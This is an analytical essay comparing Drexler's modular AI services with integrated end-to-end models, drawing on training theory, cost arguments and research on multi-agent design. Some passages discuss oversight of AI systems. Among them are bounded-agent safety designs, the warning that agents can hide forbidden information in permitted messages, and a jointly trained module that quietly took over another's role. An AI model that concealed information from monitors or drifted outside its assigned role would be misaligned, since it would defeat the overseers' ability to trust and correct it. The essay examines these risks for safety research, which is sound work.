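The open agency model defines roles but specifies little about what kind of system should fill them. Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one very capable model could in principle fill every role. He accepted that a single agent may be efficient for fast, narrow tasks such as driving. For large projects, he thought that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks, and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory.

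This brings Drexler closer to Shah. The best available component may be a large network trained as a whole, while people design the roles in the organisation around it. They would still disagree about whether those roles help. Tobin's experience with hand-built graphs of language-model calls suggests that a fixed division of labour can hinder a system in situations its designers did not anticipate. The open agency model is less rigid, because people can revise its plans as they go, but it still separates planning from execution. Drexler wanted this separation partly for accountability and safety, so he could defend it even where it reduced performance somewhat.

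### Generality as a specialised role

In June 2025, Drexler returned to the case for many smaller models, this time with an argument about cost. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, starts from the computation needed to train a model. That computation grows roughly as N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data. To make the best use of their size, larger models need proportionally more data, so D grows in step with N and the total grows as N². A model one tenth the size therefore takes about one hundredth of the computation. With the budget for one model of 500 billion parameters, developers could train any of the following:

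| Number of models | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Training data in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | D |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 × D |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 × D |

Drexler emphasised the total number of parameters. On his figures, the smaller models together could hold 10 to 100 times as much information and do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar of running costs.

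The last column, which he did not discuss, follows from his assumptions and makes the comparison less favourable. A hundred models would need ten times as much data in total as the large one. If developers can't find that much specialised material, the models will have to train on overlapping text, and much of their combined capacity will go to storing the same things, such as the grammar and common sense that every model needs. This is another form of Ngo's point about shared faculties. The calculation also measures how much the models can store, not what they can do. A hundred specialists may know more in total than one large model and still fail at a problem that requires a lot of knowledge at once.

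Drexler recognised that specialised models require human work as well as computation. Someone has to decide where specialisation makes sense, select the training data and judge the results, and the people who can do this for medicine or materials science rarely work at AI companies. Coordinating many models has also been difficult. Developers therefore scaled up general models, which was easier, and Drexler admitted that training one model on everything had proved unexpectedly powerful. He expected both obstacles to shrink as AI systems help experts train their own models and take over the coordination. Cardiologists, for example, might build a cardiology model and later extend it to combine images with simulations of the heart's electrical activity. The cost argument for composing services depends on this forecast.

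In this picture, large models specialise in interpreting requests, keeping track of the context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models provide depth in particular fields and handle most of the work. Drexler noted that in mid-2025 the strongest models for vision, speech recognition and robot control had at most about two billion parameters, while the strongest language models had hundreds of billions or more. He also described Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni shows how much a general model can gain from outside resources, but it is weaker evidence for replacing large models with many small ones, since databases and most ordinary software are not trained models.

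Drexler expected models to communicate increasingly through vectors, because converting everything to text loses information. He also counted on explicit interfaces and comprehensible components to make these systems easier to oversee. As Shah had pointed out in 2019, these two expectations are in tension. People might still know what each component is for, but they would find it harder to check the information the components exchanged.

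In a footnote to the same essay, Drexler wrote that in 2019 he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but he thought the broader picture still held. Human knowledge has a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised branches, and he expected any practical system with civilisation-scale knowledge to have a similar structure. The comparison is plausible, but an integrated network could also have this structure without keeping the branches in separate models.

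Drexler's claims were bolder by January 2026. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), which he edited from the AI model Claude's synthesis of his earlier essays, states that compound systems, which have several components, have become dominant and that orchestration is now central. It describes current AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature", and attributes the expectation of a unified agent partly to people's familiarity with evolved minds. To support the claim of dominance, Drexler quoted a Berkeley AI Research article from February 2024, almost two years earlier, which made the weaker claim that compound systems were increasingly producing the best results. The category is also very broad, because it includes a single general model with a search tool and a calculator.

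That month Jack Clark, in *Import AI 441*, credited Drexler with anticipating, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. Ngo and Shah had largely accepted that forecast in 2019 but disputed what would follow, so the popularity of services so far fits either view.

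## Positions between the two

Some writers accept much of what Ngo and Shah said about training, but still expect or want AI to work as many separate systems.

### One model, many services

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had overlooked foundation models in his report. Developers train these large networks once on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. Barnett got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest to automate, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. Barnett thought this approach made sense only while training budgets were tiny.

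He illustrated the waste with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any task from scratch, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but 1,000 tasks cost $1,000 trillion with separate training and about $2 trillion with the general model. After two years, an industry spending $1 trillion a year would have automated two tasks with separate training, or 1,001 with the general model.

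Barnett therefore expected much of automation to arrive at once, contrary to Hanson's prediction. He allowed that it might arrive more gradually, because each generation of language models had been only somewhat more general than the last. The result also depends on how much of the cost the tasks share. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, 1,000 tasks would cost about $500 trillion, only half the cost of separate training, and automation would proceed task by task.

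Barnett still expected specialised services, because general models cost more to run. Developers can adapt a model for translation and then compress it until it does little else, though a chief executive's job may need such general abilities that compression would not be worthwhile. Barnett thus accepts that different tasks draw on the same faculties (premise 5), but mainly as a point about the cost of building AI, not of running it. On his view, an economy full of specialised AI would depend on the few firms that can afford to train the best general models, which affects who controls the services.

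### Many AIs or one?

Barnett also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, disagreed. Everyone had expected developers to copy advanced AI, he replied, so the number of copies proved nothing. In the sense that mattered, the world had only a handful of AIs, because three big companies had each built one big foundation model. Their argument was about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and they applied four criteria:

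| Criterion | Kokotajlo | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Almost the same in every copy | They can vary with the instructions a copy receives |
| Memories | The same, and an upgrade reaches every copy | Agreed |
| Factions | None, and different instructions probably won't create them | Too early to say, since no one had watched groups of copies coordinate |
| Modularity | The model is not modular | Agreed, but specialised versions could still divide the work |

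On the last criterion, Barnett compared GPT-4 to human assistants, who have very general abilities and still work within a division of labour. He had used "unified entity" to mean something that acts as one, as a brain does despite its billions of neurons. Copies of GPT-4 did not plan together or pursue long-term goals, so he regarded the model as a bounded service of the kind Drexler described. He expected that if some later version took over the world, millions of copies would do it as a coalition. Kokotajlo thought that copies with the same values and memories would amount to one agent for most purposes, and said that he probably had more internal conflict than ChatGPT did.

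Barnett was mostly describing how copies behaved in 2023, while Kokotajlo was describing what the copies had in common, so both could be right. Only the modularity criterion bears directly on whether integrated systems perform better, and on that criterion the two agreed about the model itself. Kokotajlo also said it would count in Drexler's favour if different companies owned millions of adapted versions of the largest models. He saw this happening among smaller models but not the largest.

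### Services trained as one network

Barnett's services share a starting point, but developers can then adapt each one separately. The reader of Shah's 2019 summary who imagined services sending their errors back to a shared language model wanted to go further by training any group of connected services as one network. This proposal keeps the claims that joint training improves results (premise 1) and finds better representations than people can specify (part of premise 2), but people would still choose the services.

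Backpropagation cannot pass through the words that services exchange, so the reader suggested treating such services as a stochastic computation graph, a network in which some steps are random draws. Suppose a service chooses wording A with probability *p* and wording B otherwise, and the final loss is 1 after A and 3 after B. The average loss is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3, or 3 − 2*p*, which falls smoothly as *p* rises even though each run uses only one wording. Developers can estimate this slope by running the system many times, then make the choices that led to good results more likely. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) states that systems built from mixed components are not differentiable, which rules out joint training by gradients. That is true of ordinary backpropagation, but sampling makes such training possible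 for any component that assigns adjustable probabilities to its outputs.

The reader conjectured that services trained together in this way would be equivalent to an agent that maximises a utility function. If so, joint training could remove a distinction that CAIS depends on. But the reader also doubted that such a graph could usefully describe CAIS, where services keep creating new services.

Shah's objection was that the shared representation would become opaque. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, found a related problem even where the services communicate in plain text. In their first system, a language model called the decomposer reads a question and some supporting passages, then splits the question into simpler ones. A much smaller model, the solver, answers these. Training rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points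 to 55%, but the share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%, as the decomposer increasingly solved the problem itself and left the solver to copy the answer.

Cao and colleagues then added a penalty to keep each model in its role. The penalty measures the difference between a model's predictions with and without its role instructions, and grows as that difference departs from what it was before training. With the penalty, accuracy rose by only about 6 points. Averaged over three runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared.

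In the second system, a reader model was supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. When the researchers substituted passages that implied the opposite answer, the model followed them 86% of the time before joint training. Afterwards it followed them 54% of the time, close to chance, because it had learned to rely on its own memory.

These results support Shah's worry, but not quite for the reason Shah gave. Anyone who read the decomposer's questions could have found the answers in them, but the reader model's messages contained no such clue, and it took an experiment to detect the change. In both systems, people could still tell the parts apart but could no longer trust the labels they had given them. This is a weaker finding than premise 7, which claims that end-to-end training makes parts inseparable. Enforcing roles also doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a separate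 test of penalty strengths, the second system was more accurate with the mildest penalty than with none. However, the models were small, and the solver was so tiny that training strongly favoured shifting its work to the decomposer.

Other developers have replaced the text between agents with vectors, as Drexler had suggested. In the system described in *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each agent adds to a shared store of the vectors that a language model normally uses only internally as it reads and writes, and the last agent answers from this store. Using a model with 8 billion parameters, the trained system scored 76.7% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for a team that exchanged vectors without training and 50% for a team that communicated in text. On elementary science questions, the trained system only tied with the untrained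 vector team at 85.8%, just ahead of the text team's 84.2%.

Yu and colleagues first trained their system on 210 mathematics problems and apparently did not train the text team on them, so training may have helped in ways unrelated to communication. It is also unclear whether they trained every agent in their system. Their equations carry the error back through all the agents, but their diagram of the procedure shows adjustments only to the last one. If the diagram is right, training improved how the last agent read the others' messages but not how the others wrote them.

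### Patchwork AGI

Joint training needs someone with access to all the services. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider what might happen without such a person. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do whatever people routinely do, although no single agent can. They cite CAIS as a precedent but are most concerned about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it.

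Their example is a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract figures from the filings, and a third to run code that analyses trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary itself. No agent in the example could have produced the report alone, but the agents differ mainly in their tools. A single model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do the whole job. Deep Research already combined the searching and the writing.

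The economic argument is stronger, and resembles Barnett's point about running costs. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if the general model becomes much cheaper, a specialist may still cost slightly less. Demand would then produce many kinds of agents, and much of the progress would come from better ways of assigning work to them.

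Tomašev and colleagues say the outcome depends on several conditions. The agents need complementary skills, which can come from different tools, training or surrounding software. They also need to find and understand one another, so shared communication standards matter as much as skills. Finally, using agents has to be cheap and easy. If connecting them stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later, if at all. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow very quickly. A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden jump, although agents that can hire one another may not need one.

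It would not be obvious when such a network had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. This test becomes harder to pass as individual models improve. The paper describes most models as limited to software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but by late 2026 the strongest models often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

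The hypothesis is compatible with parts of the integration argument. It concerns what comes first, so a single system could still overtake the patchwork later (premise 3). The agents could be copies of one base model, which would fit the claim about shared faculties (premise 5). But Tomašev and colleagues have to reject the claim that many valuable tasks resist division (premise 4), at least for enough tasks to make the network general. They also use firms and markets, rather than the individual human mind, as precedents for general intelligence (premise 6). The result could still be agent-like, since they expect some groups of agents to act as coherent entities, much as corporations do. Ngo had described one way this could happen in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice, and its separate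 systems may then merge into one that makes the decisions.

### Bounded agents by design

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, want developers to divide AI systems deliberately. They propose limiting each agent's information, computing power, authority or available actions, and combining agents through interfaces that people can inspect. A bounded agent can still be very good at its own task, as a calculator is nearly perfect at arithmetic even though it can't prove theorems. The main motive is safety, because a harmful act that needs several powers becomes harder if no agent holds all of them. They also expect some performance gains. A general model could work out how to do a task, developers could turn the method into a narrow component, and another component could check its results. This should make a system more reliable wherever answers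 are easier to check than to find.

Having one agent check another helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the first agent is wrong 10% of the time. If the second misses 10% of errors, whatever their kind, only 1% of answers are wrong and undetected. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it misses every error and the figure is 10%. Agents adapted from one foundation model, as in Barnett's picture, may well share blind spots.

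Good components do not guarantee a good system either. If one agent is allowed to summarise private records and another to send out approved summaries, a summary might still reveal a secret even though both agents follow their rules. Hyland and colleagues say the field needs theorems about when guarantees for the parts extend to the whole, and without them modularity is only a rule of thumb. They also warn that agents can hide forbidden information in permitted messages. The decomposer that Cao and colleagues trained did something close to this, which suggests that joint training would make the proposal's conditions harder to meet.

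Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that an orchestrator with broad abilities and access to everything would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. They suggest limiting orchestrators by giving them narrow mandates, having several check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. This responds directly to Ngo's dilemma, but they have not yet shown that orchestrators with such limits can compete.

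Hyland and colleagues agree that large single models are opaque (premise 7) and that some valuable work is hard to divide (premise 4), including open-ended research, complex strategy and combining distant fields. They accept that their systems will have less general capability for the same amount of computation, but think the added control is worth it. They therefore dispute whether developers should adopt whatever performs best (premise 8), while admitting that their approach is not the default. For tasks that need generality, they would bring in a more general agent or a person. Ngo's essay is probably such a task. If much valuable work is like it, the general agent will do most of that work, and the bounded agents around it will mainly limit what it can see and do.

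## When joint training should beat separate training, in theory

Shah expected end-to-end systems to overtake structured ones as compute and data grow, but did not work out why joint training should help. Researchers have since studied this question in small, idealised tasks. They found that joint training helps when people have given a part the wrong job or interface, but it can fail completely when the final result carries too little information about each part's mistakes.

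### What an interface discards

Suppose a customer in a noisy restaurant says "tengo hambre", Spanish for "I'm hungry", to a speech cascade. The recogniser compares that transcript with "tengo hombre" ("I have a man"), which fits the sound slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.6 against 0.4. But before hearing anything, someone who knew the situation would give "tengo hambre" a probability of 0.9 and "tengo hombre" 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each phrase's likelihood by its prior probability, then divides each product by the sum of the two.

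| Transcript | Likelihood from sound | Prior from context | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tengo hombre | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14 |
| tengo hambre | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86 |

A cascade passes on only its best transcript, so a recogniser that works from sound alone will send "tengo hombre", which is probably wrong. Even a translator that has the context can't recover the alternative, however much it is trained. No calculation on a message can add information about the original that the message lacks, a principle called the data processing inequality.

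The interface causes this loss, not separate training as such. The recogniser could send both transcripts with their likelihoods, and a separately trained translator could do the multiplication. But the designers would have to foresee that the second transcript matters, along with everything else that affects a translation. Joint training instead uses the error in the final translation to adjust what the recogniser sends. This supports the claim that training finds better interfaces than people can specify (part of premise 2), but only where designers have left out something important.

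### When each part has the wrong target

Separate training can also go wrong when a part's measure of error differs from the whole system's goal. Suppose a bakery's customers want 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 loaves a day, each equally often. An unsold loaf costs the bakery €1 and a missed sale costs €4. One program forecasts demand as a single number, and another orders exactly that many loaves. If engineers train the forecaster to minimise its squared error, it predicts the average, 100, and the bakery loses an average of €30 a day. If they train it on the final cost, it can learn to predict 110, which is a worse forecast by squared error but reduces the average loss to €20.

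The forecaster's model was wrong because it treated demand as a fixed number. If it had reported the full range of possible demand, the ordering program could have reached 110 without joint training.

In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) analysed such problems in general. When the model cannot represent the true pattern, choosing its parameters to minimise the loss from the final decision leads to better decisions. When the model can represent it and data is plentiful, separate estimation does better across the whole distribution of losses, not just on average. Standard estimation uses the data most efficiently to locate the parameters, while fitting to the decision loss gives noisier estimates. In this case, excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observations under either method,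 so separate estimation has a smaller constant, not a faster rate. The proof assumes smooth problems and models with a fixed set of parameters, so the results are only suggestive for neural networks.

Inside deep networks, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, identified another way for a part to learn the wrong thing. Their example is a network that has to learn the function

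x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the higher layers would use it to build the bracketed square. If engineers train the lower layers alone, those layers fit as much of the whole function as they can, and may learn something like (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. The unwanted x₃ term roughly approximates the square, which the lower layers are too simple to represent, and any layers added later will build on this mistake. In joint training, the higher layers gradually fit the square, so the x₃ term no longer helps reduce the error, and further training removes it from the lower layers.

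Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a form of joint training can learn a class of such layered functions with a manageable amount of data and time. They assumed units that square their inputs, particular input distributions, and a target in which each level contributes much less than the one below. They knew of no way to make layer-by-layer training work on this class, but they did not prove that it must fail. They saw a similar effect in an image-recognition network, whose first layer stopped improving when trained alone, then improved again once the other layers were training with it.

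Separate training can match joint training when someone can state in advance what a good output from the first module looks like. Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, did this for classification with two modules. Roughly, the first module should push examples of different classes apart, whatever weights the second module later learns. They proved that if the second module is a linear classifier behind a fixed transformation, training the first module this way and then training the second minimises the same overall loss as joint training. On a standard set of small photographs, the second module reached 94.88% accuracy with one labelled picture per class, compared with 94.93% with all 50,000 labels, though the first module had already learned from pairs of pictures known to differ in class. Ngo's essay-writing task has no comparable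 formula, because it is hard to say what makes an understanding of Drexler's ideas good without reference to the essay that will use it.

### How the final signal vanishes

All these cases depend on the final error containing enough information to correct the parts, which it may not. Suppose a system has five parts, each of which must work out a hidden label that is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the five labels. Early in training, each part is right 55% of the time, so the correlation between its guess and the true label (the average of their product) is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1. If the parts make their mistakes independently, the correlation between the system's answer and the right answer is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which means the system is right 50.0005% of the time.

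An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n through chance alone, so detecting a correlation of c takes roughly 1/c² examples. That is about 10 billion examples for the whole system. With direct labels for each part, the correlation to detect is 0.1, so about 100 examples per part are enough.

This result depends on the answer being a product of the five labels. If it were their sum, each part's guess would have a correlation of 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, with the total, and about 500 examples would be enough to detect it. A good guess about one term of a sum helps whatever the other parts do, but a product becomes random if even one part guesses at random. Practical tasks vary in how much damage one error does, since a translation with one wrong word is still mostly right, while one wrong step can ruin a proof.

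In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tested the product case. Each picture showed a straight line, labelled +1 if it sloped up and −1 if it sloped down. The network received one or more pictures and had to output the product of their labels. One sub-network scored each picture and a second combined the scores. When trained only on the product, the network learned the task with one or two pictures but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When training also used the label of each picture, 2,500 steps were enough.

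They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, with random Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a linear rule. It measures how much the gradient, the set of slopes that guides training, depends on which rule is correct. This dependence shrinks exponentially as k grows, whatever the network's design, so the gradients for different rules soon become almost identical. The theorem covers gradient-based training towards a rule drawn at random from a large set, so a network might still learn a particular product that happens to suit it. The experiment also doesn't favour separate training as such, because the successful version still used the final answer and its advantage came from the extra labels.

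Parts can also hold each other back when the target is not a product. Glasmachers stacked small modules, each of which only had to encode one of ten symbols as four numbers and then reproduce it. Training time grew roughly tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed within the limit of a billion gradient calculations. In a second experiment, a simulated robot planned five moves on a small board, using one module to predict the results of moves and another to choose them. Trained together, the modules succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned reliably when trained separately, the predictor from random moves and the module that chose moves from an already trained predictor.

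These modules depended on each other to learn, since bad predictions lead to bad choices and bad choices produce uninformative experience. Glasmachers acknowledged that the tasks were contrived and that random moves would explore a larger world inefficiently. The stacked modules also lacked the shortcut connections that help gradients reach the early layers of many modern networks, so the tenfold growth may be due more to that design than to end-to-end learning in general.

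Dividing a task can also reduce the number of combinations that the training data has to cover. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) compares one small network with a two-stage pipeline on the last digit of a·b + c·d, with 160 training examples for each. If each letter stands for a digit, there are 10,000 possible questions, but only 100 pairs of digits to multiply and 100 pairs of results to add. At the better of two training settings, the pipeline learned the task in all ten runs, while the single network never did. But the pipeline had mostly memorised its small tables. In one run it was right on 97% of the sums it had seen and 10% of the others. *Modularization of End-to-End Learning* (Melnik, Schilling and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger reduction, to about 25,000 steps instead of 25 million, in three arcade games that people had first divided into objects such as balls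 and paddles.

### Showing every step or only the answer

A more recent body of theory concerns how much it helps to see the intermediate steps. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, consider a rule that writes T symbols, one at a time, each based on the text so far. The last symbol is the answer. During training, a learner sees either the whole chain or only the answer. In both cases, it is tested on predicting the answer to a new question.

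The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the set of possible rules is. Joshi and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, D, the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule producing every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. The number of examples grows at most in proportion to D × log T when the steps are shown, but can grow in proportion to D × T with answers alone. If D is 10 and T is 1,000, then for some sets of rules, any learner given fewer than 5,000 answer-only examples can be wrong on at least a quarter of new questions. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later showed that the number needed does not have to depend on T when the steps are shown. With answers alone, it can range from a constant to a number that grows linearly with T, depending on the rules.

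These theorems assume that the true rule is in the set and always gives the same output for the same input. Language models choose words partly at random, and *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to that case. Learning from answers alone then needs at most about T/ε times as many examples as learning from the steps, where ε is the permitted error, provided the learner that sees the steps is held to a somewhat stricter standard of accuracy.

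The gaps so far are much smaller than the 10 billion in the product example, because these results count only examples and allow unlimited computation. When computation is limited, the type of training data can determine whether efficient learning is possible. For rules that add up weighted versions of the last d symbols and compare the total with a threshold, Joshi and colleagues show that a learner can find a suitable rule efficiently from complete chains. No efficient method exists for learning from answers alone, assuming that certain simple circuits are hard to learn, which follows from common assumptions in cryptography.

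Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that, with enough labelled intermediate steps, a simple neural network can efficiently learn anything that a computer can efficiently calculate. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to report whether a hidden half of its input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With 32 input bits, it learned the task easily when given labelled steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training updates. Their method needs many labelled steps, and they left open whether a few would be enough.

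In each of these results, one model learns all the steps. Dividing a problem into steps helps because it provides information about them, and developers can give that information to a single network. The theory therefore supports Drexler less than it first seems to. Joshi and colleagues also assume that the same rule applies at every step. If each step had its own rule, as in a chain of specialised modules, the number of examples needed would grow with the length of the chain, even if every step was visible. This difference supports Ngo's point about shared faculties (premise 5), at least for tasks that use the same skill repeatedly.

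Step-by-step feedback is not always a large advantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies reinforcement learning in which the final reward is the sum of the rewards for individual steps. A learner can estimate the step rewards by finding values that add up to the observed totals. The paper proves that, as the number of steps grows, learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, provided the training data covers the situations that the improved system will meet. If so, the benefit of step-by-step feedback that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports for mathematics may come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the final reward. The proof depends on the final reward being a sum, which also made the signal easy to find in the example with five labels.

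### Checking a system part by part

Engineers also need data to check a finished system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose company Mobileye works on driving, made this their main argument for modules in driving in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Confirming a failure rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, so if a system fails once in a billion cases, testers have to observe about a billion cases before they can expect to see one failure.

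Testing parts separately can take far fewer examples than testing the whole system. Suppose an accident happens only if three things go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and earlier failures make each later one at most 1.1 times as likely. The probability of an accident is then at most 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 in a billion billion. Testers can confirm each of the three rates with about ten million examples, but they would need around 10¹⁸ to confirm the combined rate directly.

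This depends heavily on the failures being nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend this assumption by arguing, for example, that a car directly ahead is easier to detect than one at the edge of the image. But if a snowstorm disables all three safeguards once in a billion cases, the true accident rate is hundreds of millions of times higher than the calculated limit. They also assume that the system almost never fails when all its parts work, and suggest a burst tyre as an exception. Mismatches between parts would also be exceptions, and these are the failures to expect if the designers have divided the task badly.

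The argument is about testing, so engineers could in principle train the parts jointly and still test them one by one. But each part would have to keep its function during training, and the parts of the models that Cao and colleagues trained did not.

### What pretraining and scale change

More data and larger models don't recover information that an interface discards. But they may weaken the bakery argument, because a larger model is more likely to be able to represent the true pattern, and Elmachtoub and colleagues found that separate estimation performs better when it can.

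A larger network does not restore the vanishing signal either, because the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues holds for any design. More data does help, but in the product example each additional part multiplies the number of examples needed by 100. If the available data grew tenfold every two years, end-to-end training could handle one more part every four years. This would produce the pattern that Shah predicted, though for some tasks the wait would be very long.

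Pretraining, an earlier round of training on broad data, has a much larger effect because it changes the starting point. The numbers for five parts are as follows.

| Each part is right | Correlation of each part | Correlation of the product | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 10 billion |
| 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.031 | About 1,000 |
| 95% of the time | 0.9 | 0.59 | About 3 |

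A system can therefore learn from final answers alone if its parts are already fairly good, but this has to be true of all the parts. When Glasmachers placed four untrained modules on top of a digit recogniser with well-tuned filters, the combination learned nothing.

Experiments with small transformers fit this account. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trains them to report whether 50 bits contain an odd or even number of ones, using texts that include only a few long, worked solutions. Predicting the next symbol in these texts was not enough to learn the task, but adding a second stage of reinforcement learning was. Easier problems can play the same role as worked solutions. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies tasks that apply k operations in a row. For a broad class of efficient algorithms,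 the number of examples needed to learn from the final answers to the full task grows exponentially with k. If training starts with short chains and moves on to longer ones, the growth is only polynomial, because the answers to the short problems are the intermediate steps of the long ones.

Large language models get both kinds of help from ordinary text, in which people explain their reasoning and solve easy problems as well as hard ones. Reinforcement learning on final answers can then work without contradicting the negative theorems, because the model no longer starts from nothing. People still supply much of the knowledge of how to divide a problem, but through their writing rather than through an engineer's choice of modules. For a task that few people have written down step by step, developers would still have to provide the steps or find easier versions to start from.

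## Speech, translation, games and mathematics

Ngo's and Shah's forecast starts from the observation (premise 1) that on many tasks, systems trained end to end have overtaken systems assembled from designed modules. These comparisons are usually confounded, because the newer system also had more data, more computing power and a better network, so the effect of end-to-end training can't be separated from the others. Some of the losing systems had parts whose jobs people had designed, while others differed from the winner mainly in how engineers trained the parts.

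### The older contests

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. When they averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images, the top five guesses missed the right label 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. The rival trained a classifier on features computed from hand-written formulas. The contest therefore compared learned features with hand-written ones, but did not compare joint with separate training. By 2014 researchers were getting excellent results on new tasks by training the parts separately: they froze the features of such a network and trained a simple classifier on them.

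End-to-end learning took longer to succeed in speech recognition. Conventional recognisers combined a model of sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan et al., 2015) trained a single network on about 2,000 hours of Google voice searches. Its error rate was 14.1%, or 10.3% with a separate language model to re-rank its guesses, compared with 8.0% for the conventional system. Two years later, with 12,500 hours of speech and many changes to the network and its training, Google's single network reached 5.6%, against 6.7% for the conventional system on the same test. Shah's threshold predicts a reversal like this, but too much else changed between the two results to attribute it to any one cause.

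Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles came closer to isolating the effect of data in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Phrase-based translators looked up short phrases in a table learned from translated texts, then used separately trained components to choose and order them. Koehn and Knowles trained a phrase-based system and a single neural network on the same English and Spanish texts and scored both in BLEU:

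| Training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million words | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million words | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million words | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Testing Shah's claim requires this kind of evidence, which tracks the gap as resources grow. The modular system could also use untranslated text. With a larger language model trained on such text, it reached 30.4 in the last row, which removed most of the neural network's lead. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang found in 2019 that better-tuned neural networks needed far less data to outperform modular systems, so the threshold depends on engineering skill as well as resources.

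### Speech translation, where cascades still compete

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs a yearly evaluation in which research teams translate the same recordings. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (Ahmad, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that four teams entered the track for recorded speech with 38 sets of translations, all produced by cascades. The organisers had wanted to find out whether cascades were still better than direct systems, but nobody entered a direct system, so they learned only which approach the teams expected to work.

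By then cascades had more stages than a recogniser and a translator. In the entry from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the recogniser passed on several candidate transcripts, and a language model used them to write a better one. A translation model then translated that transcript, and another language model edited the translation. Passing on several candidates reduces the loss in the "tengo hambre" example without joint training. The team skipped this refinement for television series and workout videos because it helped less when recognition was poor.

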